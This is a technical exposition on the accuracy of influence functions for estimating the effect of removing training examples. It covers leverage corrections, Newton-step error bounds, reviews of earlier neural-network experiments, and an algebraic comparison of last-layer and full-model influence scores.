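With 100 training examples, a direction with eigenvalue 0.005 has a total curvature of 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. An example with a component of 0.5 along that direction contributes 0.5² = 0.25 of this total, so its leverage from this direction alone is 0.5. Removing the example halves the curvature along the direction, so the parameters move twice as far along it as the influence function predicts.

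The table keeps the same example, with a residual of 1, and varies only the curvature of the direction it lies along.

| Hessian eigenvalue | Leverage | Predicted displacement | True displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The predicted displacement and the leverage both have the Hessian eigenvalue in the denominator, so examples that lie along dominant inverse-Hessian directions tend to be both the most influential and the worst estimated. Koh and Liang showed how much influence such examples can have. They trained only the top layer of an image network on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, then altered one training picture by amounts too small to see. Retraining with the altered picture flipped the prediction on 335 of the 591 test pictures that the model had classified correctly. They observed that the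 attack worked by moving the training picture along a direction of low variance.

A search for the highest influence scores can still miss the examples with the highest leverage, because the model fits them so closely that their residuals are tiny. Let $h$ be an example's leverage and $r_-$ its residual under a model trained without it. Removing the example changes its own prediction by $hr_-$ in magnitude, but the influence estimate is only $h(1-h)r_-$. For a fixed $r_-$, the estimate peaks at a leverage of 0.5 and then falls towards zero, while the true effect keeps growing. In the two-parameter model from the previous section, example B has a leverage of 0.91 when the weight decay is 0.05. Removing it moves $\theta_2$ by 0.91, but the influence estimate is 0.08.

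Most examples have much lower leverage than this. The shares in each direction add up to 1 over the training set, so the average leverage in linear regression is $p/n$, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Weight decay of strength $\gamma$ brings the average down to

$$\frac1n\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\gamma},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is now the curvature from the data alone. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) also gives a ceiling for each example. If no input is longer than $R$ and no eigenvalue is below $\mu$, the leverage is at most $R^2/(n\mu)$, which shrinks as $1/n$.

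That upper bound is useful only if the inputs have no extreme outliers and the smallest eigenvalue stays well above zero. Konrad and Kuschnig describe a regression on 1,295 sparrows in which removing one bird moved the slope from 0.011 to 0.219. They suggest someone may have swapped two of the bird's measurements.

### Removing several examples

The influence estimate for a set is the sum of the estimates for its members, which can make the error much worse. Suppose the training data contains two identical examples, each with a leverage of 0.4. The correction factor for removing one of them is $1/(1-0.4)$, or 1.67. Removing both takes away 80% of the curvature they share, so the factor is $1/(1-0.8)$, or 5. Adding two individually corrected estimates would therefore still give a third of the true effect.

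The overlap between examples $i$ and $j$ is the cross-leverage, $\frac1n x_i^\top H^{-1}x_j$. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) uses it to study why picking the examples with the highest individual scores can fail to find the most influential set, even in linear regression. For least squares, Konrad and Kuschnig give an exact formula that avoids refitting:

$$\hat\theta_{-S}-\hat\theta=-\Big(\sum_{j\notin S}x_jx_j^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}x_ir_i,$$

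where $S$ is the removed set and $\lambda$ is an optional penalty. The only difference from the influence estimate is that the matrix leaves out the removed examples.

Konrad and Kuschnig conclude that influence functions systematically underestimate the effects of both highly influential points and sets. For single points in linear regression, this follows because the true effect is the predicted effect times $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the point's leverage, and this factor is never below 1. The claim is too strong for sets whose members have opposing effects. Suppose one example has a predicted effect of $+1$ on a test prediction and a leverage of 0.5, and another has a predicted effect of $-1.5$ and almost no leverage. If their cross-leverage is zero, their true effects add, so the predicted total is $-0.5$ but the true total is about $2-1.5=+0.5$. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for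 Measuring Group Effects* (2019) also gives counterexamples for general groups, but finds that underestimation holds when the removed examples are all copies of one point.

### Curved losses and the Newton step

For logistic regression and other models with a non-quadratic loss, it helps to split the error in two. The intermediate quantity is the Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the remaining examples:

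$$\Delta_{\text{N}}=\frac1nH_{-z}^{-1}g,\qquad H_{-z}=H-\frac1n\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step is the leverage error. The Newton step differs from retraining because the curvature changes as the parameters move. In linear regression the curvature is constant, so the Newton step matches retraining exactly.

In binary logistic regression, an example's leverage is

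$$h=\frac1n\,\hat p(1-\hat p)\,x^\top H^{-1}x,$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability, and the Newton step is again the influence estimate divided by $1-h$. This costs little extra, since $H^{-1}x$ already comes up in the influence calculation. In a classifier with ten classes each example adds curvature in up to nine directions, so the correction takes about nine inverse-Hessian-vector products per example. That is affordable for a short list of top-scoring examples.

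Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested this correction on logistic regression for five datasets of images, text and sound, mostly with features from frozen networks. They removed sets of 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the measured effects with the summed estimates for the removed examples, with and without the correction. The uncorrected estimates were typically too small, while the corrected ones were close to the true effects in nearly every case. On a dataset of film reviews, the uncorrected estimates were accurate when there were many more examples than parameters, and got worse as the number of examples fell. On pictures of dogs and fish, with 2,048 features and 1,800 examples, they were accurate only with strong weight decay.

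In another test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set. Influence functions tended to underestimate how much removing the copy would change the prediction on that image, and the corrected estimate was much closer.

These models train only a layer on top of fixed features, so the shortfall comes from leverage, not non-convexity. Leverage is therefore worth checking even when scoring only the last layer, especially if that layer has about as many parameters as there are training examples. Summing the corrected estimates works for sets of examples because examples in high dimensions usually overlap little, so it would fail on data with many near-duplicates.

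Theory also suggests that leverage often accounts for the larger part of the error. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses logistic regression with $d$ random Gaussian features, where $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. For a single removal, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the Newton step misses the retrained parameters by about $d/n^2$. The gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step is $\sqrt d$ times larger, about $d^{3/2}/n^2$, as expected from multiplying a leverage of about $d/n$ by a displacement of about $\sqrt d/n$.

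*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) also uses the leave-one-out Hessian, rather than the full one, in its formula for the effect of removing a point. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, note that the full Hessian can replace the reweighted one when the fraction of data removed is small. But a small fraction isn't sufficient, because in the example with 100 data points, removing 1% of the data halved the curvature in one direction.

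### A bound on the remaining error

Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates*, bound the error of the Newton step. For the removal of one example from a fully converged model, their full-parameter bound is

$$|\text{error}|\;\le\;\frac{C_f\,C_H}{2\sigma}\,\Big\lVert\frac1nH_{-z}^{-1}g\Big\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{C_f\,C_H\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{2n^2\sigma^3}.$$

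The error here is the difference in some quantity, such as the test loss, between the retrained model and the model after the Newton step. The constants are:

- $C_f$, the most that this quantity can change per unit of movement in the parameters.
- $C_H$, the most that the Hessian can change per unit of movement. It is zero for a quadratic loss.
- $\sigma$, the smallest curvature of the remaining loss, anywhere in a region that contains the original, edited and retrained models.

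The bound follows from the gradient left after the Newton step. Over a step of length $s$, the Hessian changes by at most $C_Hs$, which leaves a gradient of at most $\frac12C_Hs^2$. If the curvature is at least $\sigma$, the parameters are then within $C_Hs^2/(2\sigma)$ of the minimum. Multiplying this distance by $C_f$ bounds the resulting change in the test loss.

The right-hand bound divides by the smallest curvature three times, twice in the squared step length and once in the distance to the minimum, so halving the curvature makes the bound eight times larger. If $n$ is 50,000 and $C_f$, $C_H$ and the gradient's length are all 1, a smallest curvature of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.0002, a tenth of the largest effect that the Newton step could predict. At 0.001 the bound is 0.2, which is useless because it is ten times the largest effect the step could predict at that curvature.

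This is a worst case, in which the whole gradient lies along the flattest direction. If the gradient's component in that direction has the typical size of $\sqrt\sigma$ and the step is mostly along it, the left-hand bound grows as $1/\sigma^2$ instead, which is still fast.

For real networks the bound is more useful as an explanation than as a number. On a small MNIST network, Lyu and colleagues estimated $C_H$ at about 130 from random movements of length 0.01. Their other figures imply a step of about 0.13 for removing a whole class of digits, thirteen times the distance over which they measured $C_H$. If the smallest curvature were 0.0001, the amount their solver added to each eigenvalue, the bound would be about 11,000 times $C_f$. They describe these measurements as a consistency check that doesn't verify the assumptions. (They also have a version of the bound for updates to a subset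 of the parameters, which matters for choosing the subset.)

The bound also leaves out the leverage error, so anyone who computes an ordinary influence score has to add that separately. The region must contain the retrained model, so one can't confirm its smallest curvature without knowing where retraining ends. Rubinstein and Hopkins make this objection to earlier bounds and prove a result that needs good curvature only around the Newton step. But for a non-convex loss, their result guarantees only that some local minimum is nearby, and retraining may end at a different one.

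### Early experiments

The early tests of influence functions on neural networks are now mostly of historical interest, but people still cite them for and against the method. Koh and Liang started with logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits, with 55,000 images, 7,840 parameters and a weight decay of 0.01. They picked a misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest influence on it, then retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. The theory predicts this match because the loss is convex and the average leverage is at most 7,840/55,000, or 0.14, even before weight decay lowers it.

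They then trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 steps it had not converged, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they used a damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. This is a good result for a non-convex model, but the test was favourable because the network was tiny and retraining began from the trained parameters. The correlation would also be the same if every estimate were too small by the same factor.

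Influence functions considerably overestimated the effects of removal in one of Koh and Liang's convex models, a linear support vector machine. Its hinge loss consists of two straight lines, so the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, and the Hessian does not indicate how soon an example will cross it. When Koh and Liang calculated influence with a smoothed version of the loss, the correlation with actual retraining rose to 0.95. The failure comes from the abrupt change in curvature during the step, which is the error that $C_H$ measures, and not from leverage or non-convexity.

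Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, reported much worse results for larger networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough for the exact Hessian to be computed. After training for 60,000 steps, they removed examples one at a time, each time training for another 7,500 steps from the same trained parameters. For a network with one hidden layer, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. In the second case the Hessian was singular, so they had to add a damping of 0.001, and the predicted parameter changes were far from the actual ones.

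Flat directions probably cause that drop. The estimate along a zero-curvature direction depends entirely on the damping, while the result of retraining depends on how far 7,500 steps can move the parameters. Non-convexity contributes by allowing flat directions and many separate minima, but a linear model with more features than examples would also have a singular Hessian.

For larger networks, Basu and colleagues used the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most influence on it. The table gives the rank correlations.

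| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Weight decay clearly helped the two small networks. The evidence is weaker for the larger ones, and three of them did better on CIFAR-10 without it. With 40 training images, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.16 when the true value is zero, so many of the smaller differences may be noise.

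### Depth, width and the largest eigenvalue

On Iris, Basu and colleagues also found that the correlation fell as networks got deeper or wider. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56. The largest Hessian eigenvalue rose with depth, so they suggested that high curvature partly caused the decline.

In the error formulas, both the leverage and the bound get worse when the smallest Hessian eigenvalues shrink. The parameters barely move in the direction with the largest eigenvalue, so the formulas give no reason to blame high curvature itself. A network with a large top eigenvalue may also have curvature that changes quickly, which would increase the error, but the experiment did not measure that.

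Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no significant effect of depth or width on the correlation, although the largest eigenvalue again rose with both. They attributed the disagreement to the earlier work's lack of repetition and statistical tests.

Another explanation is that Epifano and colleagues calculated influence from only the last layer's gradients and, in the Iris experiment, retrained only the top layer. With the earlier layers fixed, retraining the top layer is a convex problem at any network depth, so depth has little reason to matter. Their result is evidence that last-layer influence predicts last-layer retraining about equally well in shallow and deep networks, but it doesn't refute the claim that full-model influence estimates get less accurate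 with depth.

### Faults in the evaluation

Some of the reported failures are mainly problems with the retraining test. Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. But when they trained the original model for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. Removing one of the 1.2 million training images should have a far smaller effect, so the comparison mostly measured unfinished training. Adding a control run, as in the previous section, might have changed the result.

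The correlation also depends on which training and test images are used. In the small convolutional network, Basu and colleagues got high correlations for the 100 most influential training images and much lower ones for images at the 30th percentile of influence. Scores near the 30th percentile are close together, so small errors can change their order. Among the most influential images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, so a result from one test image is weak evidence about a network.

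Epifano and colleagues object to rank correlation altogether. They show that it is about 0.85 both for an Iris network whose estimates match the true changes well except in scale and for an MNIST network whose estimates differ greatly from the true changes. Rank correlation can also miss errors from leverage. Plotting actual against predicted changes would reveal these errors, because the points would lie along a line with a slope greater than 1.

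## When last-layer influence equals full-model influence

Last-layer and full-model influence use the same trained parameters and the same Hessian, so linear algebra gives the exact difference between them. We assume here that the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, which in practice usually means using a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian.

### The eigenvalue condition

Kounavis and colleagues start from the eigenvectors of the full Hessian. If the last layer has $p_C$ parameters, they assign $p_C$ of the eigenvectors to it and the others to the featurizer. Every eigenvector has one coordinate per network parameter, so the matrix of eigenvectors splits into four blocks:

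| | Last-layer coordinates | Featurizer coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors assigned to the last layer | $Q_{CC}$ | $Q_{CF}$ |
| Eigenvectors assigned to the featurizer | $Q_{FC}$ | $Q_{FF}$ |

(The paper calls the last three blocks $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.) Let $\Lambda_C$ and $\Lambda_F$ be diagonal matrices that hold the Hessian eigenvalues of the two groups. Theorem 1 of the paper is then

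$$\frac{\text{last-layer influence}}{\text{full-model influence}}=\frac{g_{C,\text{test}}^\top\left(Q_{CC}^\top\Lambda_CQ_{CC}+T_1\right)^{-1}g_C}{g_{C,\text{test}}^\top Q_{CC}^\top\Lambda_C^{-1}Q_{CC}\,g_C+T_2}.$$

Multiplying out the blocks of $H$ and $H^{-1}$ gives the two error terms:

$$T_1=Q_{FC}^\top\Lambda_FQ_{FC},$$

$$T_2=g_{C,\text{test}}^\top F_1g_C+g_{C,\text{test}}^\top F_2g_F+g_{F,\text{test}}^\top F_2^\top g_C+g_{F,\text{test}}^\top F_3g_F,$$

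where

$$F_1=Q_{FC}^\top\Lambda_F^{-1}Q_{FC},\qquad F_2=Q_{CC}^\top\Lambda_C^{-1}Q_{CF}+Q_{FC}^\top\Lambda_F^{-1}Q_{FF},$$

$$F_3=Q_{CF}^\top\Lambda_C^{-1}Q_{CF}+Q_{FF}^\top\Lambda_F^{-1}Q_{FF}.$$

These versions correct index errors in the paper's printed $F_2$ and $F_3$. $T_1$ is the curvature that the featurizer's eigenvectors add to the last layer's own block of the Hessian. $T_2$ is the part of the full-model score that doesn't come from last-layer gradients and the last layer's eigenvectors alone.

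Kounavis and colleagues argue that last-layer influence is a good approximation when the inverse eigenvalues in $\Lambda_C^{-1}$ are the largest in the network and $Q_{CC}$ contains the largest eigenvector coordinates. They write that the other three blocks and $\Lambda_F^{-1}$ are then negligible, so $T_1$ and $T_2$ can be negligible too and the ratio is close to 1.

The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that any real network meets these conditions. Another of its theorems still depends on both error terms being negligible. That theorem concerns a type of two-class model in which removing a training example raises the loss on test examples with the same label and lowers it on the others. Kounavis and colleagues leave experimental tests of its assumptions to future work.

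Their definition of "negligible" is also loose. It covers any term that changes the size of a result by no more than some bound, which they never specify. Because the definition compares sizes rather than values, adding $-2$ to a score of 1 would count as negligible, since the result, $-1$, has the same size. That is a serious gap for a paper mainly about the sign of the score.

### The featurizer's own block is never small

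One of the claims can't be right, because $Q_{FF}$ is never negligible. The eigenvectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, which implies

$$Q_{CF}^\top Q_{CF}+Q_{FF}^\top Q_{FF}=I.$$

If the last layer's eigenvectors have almost no featurizer coordinates, $Q_{CF}$ is close to zero and $Q_{FF}^\top Q_{FF}$ is close to the identity. Better alignment therefore makes $Q_{FF}$ larger. If the featurizer and the last layer have one parameter each and the misalignment angle is $\varphi$, both $Q_{CC}$ and $Q_{FF}$ equal $\cos\varphi$.

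The same is true in larger networks. *Computing the Complete CS Decomposition* (Sutton, 2007) gives an algorithm that puts all four blocks of such a matrix in diagonal form at once. In that form, $Q_{CC}$ and $Q_{FF}$ stretch vectors by the same factors, except that the larger block has extra factors, all equal to 1.

The block's contribution to the score, $g_{F,\text{test}}^\top Q_{FF}^\top\Lambda_F^{-1}Q_{FF}\,g_F$, has to be small. It depends on the featurizer's inverse eigenvalues and on the gradients of the two examples, but the eigenvalue condition doesn't include the gradients.

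### The exact gap

The ratio is an awkward measure of error because it can be huge when the full-model score is near zero, even if the two scores are close. The difference is easier to interpret, and calculating it doesn't require eigenvectors.

Let $u=H^{-1}g$ and split it into a last-layer part $u_C$ and a featurizer part $u_F$. With the blocks $H_C$, $A$ and $B$ from the first section, $Hu=g$ becomes

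$$H_Cu_C+Au_F=g_C,\qquad A^\top u_C+Bu_F=g_F.$$

Solving the left equation for $u_C$ and putting the result into the right one gives $Su_F=r$, where

$$S=B-A^\top H_C^{-1}A,\qquad r=g_F-A^\top H_C^{-1}g_C.$$

(In this section $r$ is no longer the residual of a regression.) Multiplying $u$ by the test gradient then gives

$$\text{full-model influence}=\text{last-layer influence}+r_{\text{test}}^\top S^{-1}r,$$

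with $r_{\text{test}}$ calculated from the test example's gradients in the same way.

Removing the training example and letting the last layer adjust before the featurizer shows what $r$ and $S$ mean. In the quadratic approximation, the last layer moves by $\frac1nH_C^{-1}g_C$, which accounts for the whole last-layer score. Through the coupling $A$, this movement also changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the featurizer's parameters, leaving it at $-r/n$. If $r=0$, the featurizer does not move and the last-layer score equals the full score. Otherwise, the featurizer moves by $\frac1nS^{-1}r$ while the last layer keeps readjusting.

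$S$ is therefore the featurizer's curvature when the last layer can respond. It is never greater than $B$ in any direction, because the last layer's response cancels some of the rise in the loss. *The geometry of uncertainty decomposition in profile-likelihood fits* (Coelho Lopes de Sá, 2026) derives the same matrix for particle-physics fits, where researchers estimate a few quantities while many "nuisance" parameters adjust. The paper shows that $S$ is the lowest curvature that any response of the other parameters can achieve, and that freezing some parameters can only reduce the calculated variance of the others. A last-layer score freezes the featurizer, which has a similar effect.

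Statisticians have used the matrix behind this gap for decades. Lemonte (2010), in *A log-Birnbaum–Saunders Regression Model with Asymmetric Errors*, restates Cook's 1986 formula for measuring influence on one part of a model's parameters. The formula takes the full inverse Hessian and subtracts the inverse of the other part's Hessian block. If the featurizer is the part of interest, this leaves the matrix that produces $r_{\text{test}}^\top S^{-1}r$. A last-layer score therefore omits the example's influence on the featurizer, in Cook's sense.

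### Weak coupling is not enough

Each entry of the coupling $A$ pairs a last-layer weight with a featurizer weight, and it is large when changing either weight has much the same effect on the predictions, so that the two can substitute for each other. For a Gauss-Newton Hessian, $A$ is the training-set average of $J_C^\top(\nabla_f^2L)J_F$, where $J_C$ and $J_F$ are the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the last layer and the featurizer.

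*Better Hessians Matter* reviews two reasons why such cross-terms might be small. With cross-entropy, they contain factors like $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which approach zero as the model becomes confident. For linear models and networks with one hidden layer, there is also a proof that the cross-terms at random initialisation become small relative to the diagonal blocks as the number of classes grows. The paper notes that extending this proof to deeper networks needs more work.

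The confidence argument doesn't help much here, because the same kinds of factor multiply the diagonal blocks. If every block of the Hessian shrinks a thousandfold, $A^\top H_C^{-1}$ stays the same, and so does $r$. Only the size of $A$ relative to $H_C$ and $B$ matters.

Even with no coupling at all, a gap remains. If $A=0$, then $S=B$ and $r=g_F$, so

$$\text{full-model influence}=g_{C,\text{test}}^\top H_C^{-1}g_C+g_{F,\text{test}}^\top B^{-1}g_F.$$

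The featurizer adds its own subset influence to that of the last layer. Methods such as EK-FAC, which treat each layer separately, always produce a sum like this, with one term per layer. A last-layer score keeps only the last layer's term.

### Self-influence

An example's self-influence is its influence score on itself, so the same gradient appears on both sides of the inverse Hessian. Full-model self-influence then exceeds last-layer self-influence by $r^\top S^{-1}r$, which is positive unless $r=0$ because $S$ has only positive eigenvalues.

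The inequality provides a check on an implementation. It still holds with damping if both calculations use the same constant, because $H_C+\delta I$ is then the last-layer block of $H+\delta I$. If the computed last-layer self-influence is larger than the full-model one, possible causes include different damping constants, a Hessian with negative eigenvalues and a solver that hasn't converged.

The same algebra applies to leverage, with the derivatives of the output in place of the loss gradient, so last-layer leverage is never greater than full-model leverage. Using last-layer leverage to correct a full-model score will correct it too little.

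On average, the gap in self-influence can be enormous. Suppose the Gauss-Newton Hessian is invertible without damping, and each training example has a label drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. The average outer product of the gradients is then the Hessian itself, as in the first section, so the average full-model self-influence is

$$\operatorname{trace}\big(H^{-1}\,\overline{gg^\top}\big)=\operatorname{trace}(I)=p,$$

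where $p$ is the number of parameters and the bar denotes the average. The same calculation for the last layer gives $p_C$. In a network with 10,000 parameters, 100 of them in the last layer, the averages are 10,000 and 100. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors don't appear in this result, so no amount of dominance or alignment can bring the two averages together. Damping lowers both averages, and real labels change them too, but there is no obvious reason why either would make them equal.

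The larger score is not necessarily more useful. Dorseuil and colleagues found exposed examples more reliably with last-layer scores, and they suggest that restricting the score to the last layer may act as a regulariser.

For two different examples, the gap can have either sign, but the self-influence gaps limit its size:

$$\big|r_{\text{test}}^\top S^{-1}r\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{r_{\text{test}}^\top S^{-1}r_{\text{test}}}\,\sqrt{r^\top S^{-1}r}.$$

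With 1,000 training and 100 test examples, 1,100 self-influence gaps are enough to bound the error of all 100,000 scores. If a training example's self-influence gap is 4 and a test example's is 9, their last-layer and full-model scores differ by at most 6.

### A small misalignment can matter a lot

A network with one last-layer parameter and one featurizer parameter shows how much alignment the eigenvalue condition needs. The flatter eigenvector makes an angle $\varphi$ with the last-layer axis and has eigenvalue 1. The steeper eigenvector has eigenvalue $k$, so $k$ measures how strongly the last layer dominates the inverse Hessian. To isolate the effect of curvature, we assume both examples have a featurizer gradient of zero.

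The last layer's own curvature is $\cos^2\varphi+k\sin^2\varphi$, and the last-layer score divides by it. The full-model score instead multiplies by the last-layer entry of the inverse Hessian, $\cos^2\varphi+\frac1k\sin^2\varphi$. The last-layer gradients cancel, and the ratio of the last-layer score to the full one is

$$\frac{1}{(\cos^2\varphi+k\sin^2\varphi)(\cos^2\varphi+\frac1k\sin^2\varphi)}=\frac{1}{1+\sin^2\varphi\cos^2\varphi\,\dfrac{(k-1)^2}{k}}.$$

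| Misalignment | $k=4$ | $k=100$ | $k=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 5° | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| 10° | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 45° | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |

The more the last layer dominates, the tighter the alignment has to be. To keep the last-layer score within 10% of the full-model score, the angle has to be below about 13° for $k=4$, 1.9° for $k=100$ and 0.19° for $k=10{,}000$.

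The error terms of Theorem 1 show why. At 10° and $k=100$, the flat eigenvector contributes 0.97 to the last layer's curvature, and $T_1=k\sin^2\varphi$ adds 3.02. When the featurizer gradients are zero, $T_2$ reduces to $F_1$, which is 0.0003. Dominance therefore makes $T_2$ small, as Kounavis and colleagues intended. But $T_1$ contains the featurizer's Hessian eigenvalues rather than their reciprocals, and dominance makes those eigenvalues large compared with the last layer's.

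The minimum of the loss surface lies in a long valley that runs almost parallel to the last-layer axis. The model can follow the valley floor when both parameters are free. Fixing the featurizer forces it to move exactly along the axis and up the valley's steep wall, so it moves a much shorter distance.

The formula gives the same result for $k$ and $1/k$, so if the featurizer gradients are zero, it makes no difference whether the last layer holds the flat direction or the steep one. The best case is $k=1$, where neither direction dominates and the last-layer score is exact at every angle.

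For self-influence with zero featurizer gradients, there is a lower limit on the ratio in networks of any size. Bourin, in *Symmetric norms and reverse inequalities to Davis and Hansen-Pedersen characterizations*, rederives an inequality of Mond and Pečarić that puts the limit at

$$\frac{4ab}{(a+b)^2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues. The two-parameter network reaches this limit at 45°, which is why the bottom row of the table has 0.64 for $k=4$ and 0.04 for $k=100$. With a million-to-one spread of eigenvalues, which would not be surprising in a deep network, the limit is 0.000004 and tells a practitioner nothing.

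### Perfect alignment can still give the wrong sign

Now suppose the alignment is perfect and the featurizer gradients are not zero. Let the last-layer eigenvalue be 0.01 and the featurizer eigenvalue 1, so the last layer's inverse eigenvalue is a hundred times larger. The test example's gradient is $(1,\;10)$ and the training example's is $(1,\;-12)$, with the last-layer component first. Then

$$\text{last-layer influence}=\frac{1\times1}{0.01}=100,\qquad\text{full-model influence}=100+\frac{10\times(-12)}{1}=-20.$$

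The training example is very helpful according to the last-layer score but harmful according to the full-model score. Both conditions set by Kounavis and colleagues hold: the dominant inverse eigenvalue belongs to the last layer, and its eigenvector lies exactly on the last-layer axis. $T_1$ is zero, but $T_2$ is $-120$.

The featurizer gradients in the example are large, but no more unusual than the last-layer ones. A gradient component's typical size is the square root of its eigenvalue, or 0.1 for the last layer and 1 for the featurizer, so all four components are ten or twelve times their typical size. The featurizer's larger gradients can cancel the whole advantage that the last layer gets from its small eigenvalue.

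Fitting the training data better doesn't remove the problem. In an ordinary classifier, the last-layer gradient and the featurizer gradient are both proportional to the error in the predicted probabilities, so they shrink together when the model fits an example almost perfectly.

When alignment is perfect and each part has one parameter, the gap as a fraction of the last-layer score is the product of the two examples' gradient ratios divided by $k$, where each ratio is an example's featurizer gradient divided by its last-layer gradient. In the numerical example, this fraction is $10\times(-12)/100=-1.2$. For the gap to stay below 10% at $k=100$, the product of the ratios must be below 10 in magnitude. If the two ratios are equal in magnitude, each must be below about 3.2.

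### Dominance depends on units

A more basic problem with any condition on eigenvalues is that the units in which a network stores its parameters affect the eigenvalues but not either influence score.

ReLU units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Multiplying the weights and biases of a ReLU network's last hidden layer by 10 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10 therefore leaves its predictions the same. But the gradient of the loss with respect to each last-layer weight becomes ten times larger, and the curvature becomes a hundred times larger. For the rescaled hidden layer, the gradient becomes ten times smaller and the curvature a hundred times smaller.

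Applying the same change of units to the last example gives a last-layer eigenvalue of 1 and a featurizer eigenvalue of 0.01, so the dominant inverse eigenvalue is now in the featurizer. The test gradient becomes $(10,\;1)$ and the training gradient $(10,\;-1.2)$. The last-layer score is still $10\times10/1=100$, and the full-model score is still $100-1.2/0.01=-20$.

So a practitioner could create or remove eigenvalue dominance by rescaling the parameters, without changing the predictions or either influence score. Weight decay limits this freedom during training because it penalises some scalings more than others. Damping also breaks the equivalence between scalings, because it adds the same constant to every eigenvalue regardless of the parameters' units.

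A measure of coupling that doesn't depend on units is more informative. In the two-parameter network with zero featurizer gradients, the ratio of the last-layer score to the full one is also equal to

$$1-\frac{A^2}{H_CB}.$$

The fraction works like a squared correlation. It is 0 if the two parameters don't interact and approaches 1 as they become interchangeable. At 10° and $k=100$ it is 0.74, so the ratio in the table is 0.26.

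### How much dominance helps

Greater dominance reduces the error from the featurizer gradients but increases the error from misalignment, so it does not always reduce the total error. The next table uses a misalignment of 1° and sets every gradient component to 1 for both examples.

| $k$ | Last-layer influence | Full-model influence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
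| 57 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.24 |

For small angles, the gap as a fraction of the last-layer score is roughly

$$\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt k}+\varphi\sqrt k\right)^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of featurizer to last-layer gradient, the same for both examples, and $\varphi$ is in radians. (The approximation holds while $\varphi\sqrt k$ is well below 1.) The sum is smallest at $k=\rho/\varphi$, where the gap is about $4\rho\varphi$. With $\rho=1$ and an angle of 1°, that is a gap of 7% at a $k$ of 57. If the featurizer gradients are ten times the last-layer ones, the last-layer score never gets above about 55% of the full score, however strongly the last layer dominates.

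If the eigenvector tilts the other way, the two parts of the error offset each other. With a tilt of −1° and $k=57$, both scores are 0.983. An accurate last-layer score can therefore result from two errors that cancel for this pair of gradients but may not cancel for another.

### Sufficient and unnecessary conditions

The scores are exactly equal when $r_{\text{test}}^\top S^{-1}r=0$. This holds if either $r$ or $r_{\text{test}}$ is zero, so a training example with $r=0$ has an exact last-layer score for every test example.

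This can happen without any alignment or dominance. Take

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad g=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors lie at 45° to the axes, which is as far out of alignment as possible, so each has equal weight on the featurizer and the last layer. Still, $r=1-0.5\times2=0$. Removing the example moves the last layer by $2/n$, which cancels the featurizer's slope, so the featurizer doesn't move. The last-layer score therefore equals the full score for any test gradient.

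Conversely, no property of the Hessian alone can guarantee that the scores are equal. For any Hessian, and for any network with at least one trainable featurizer parameter, some choice of gradients makes $r_{\text{test}}^\top S^{-1}r$ as large as one likes. A sufficient condition has to limit the gradients too. Under perfect alignment, for example,

$$|\text{gap}|\le\frac{\lVert g_{F,\text{test}}\rVert\,\lVert g_F\rVert}{\lambda_F},$$

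where $\lambda_F$ is the featurizer's smallest Hessian eigenvalue. If this is small compared with the last-layer score, the approximation is safe. The argument of Kounavis and colleagues works in this case, with the limit on the gradients made explicit.

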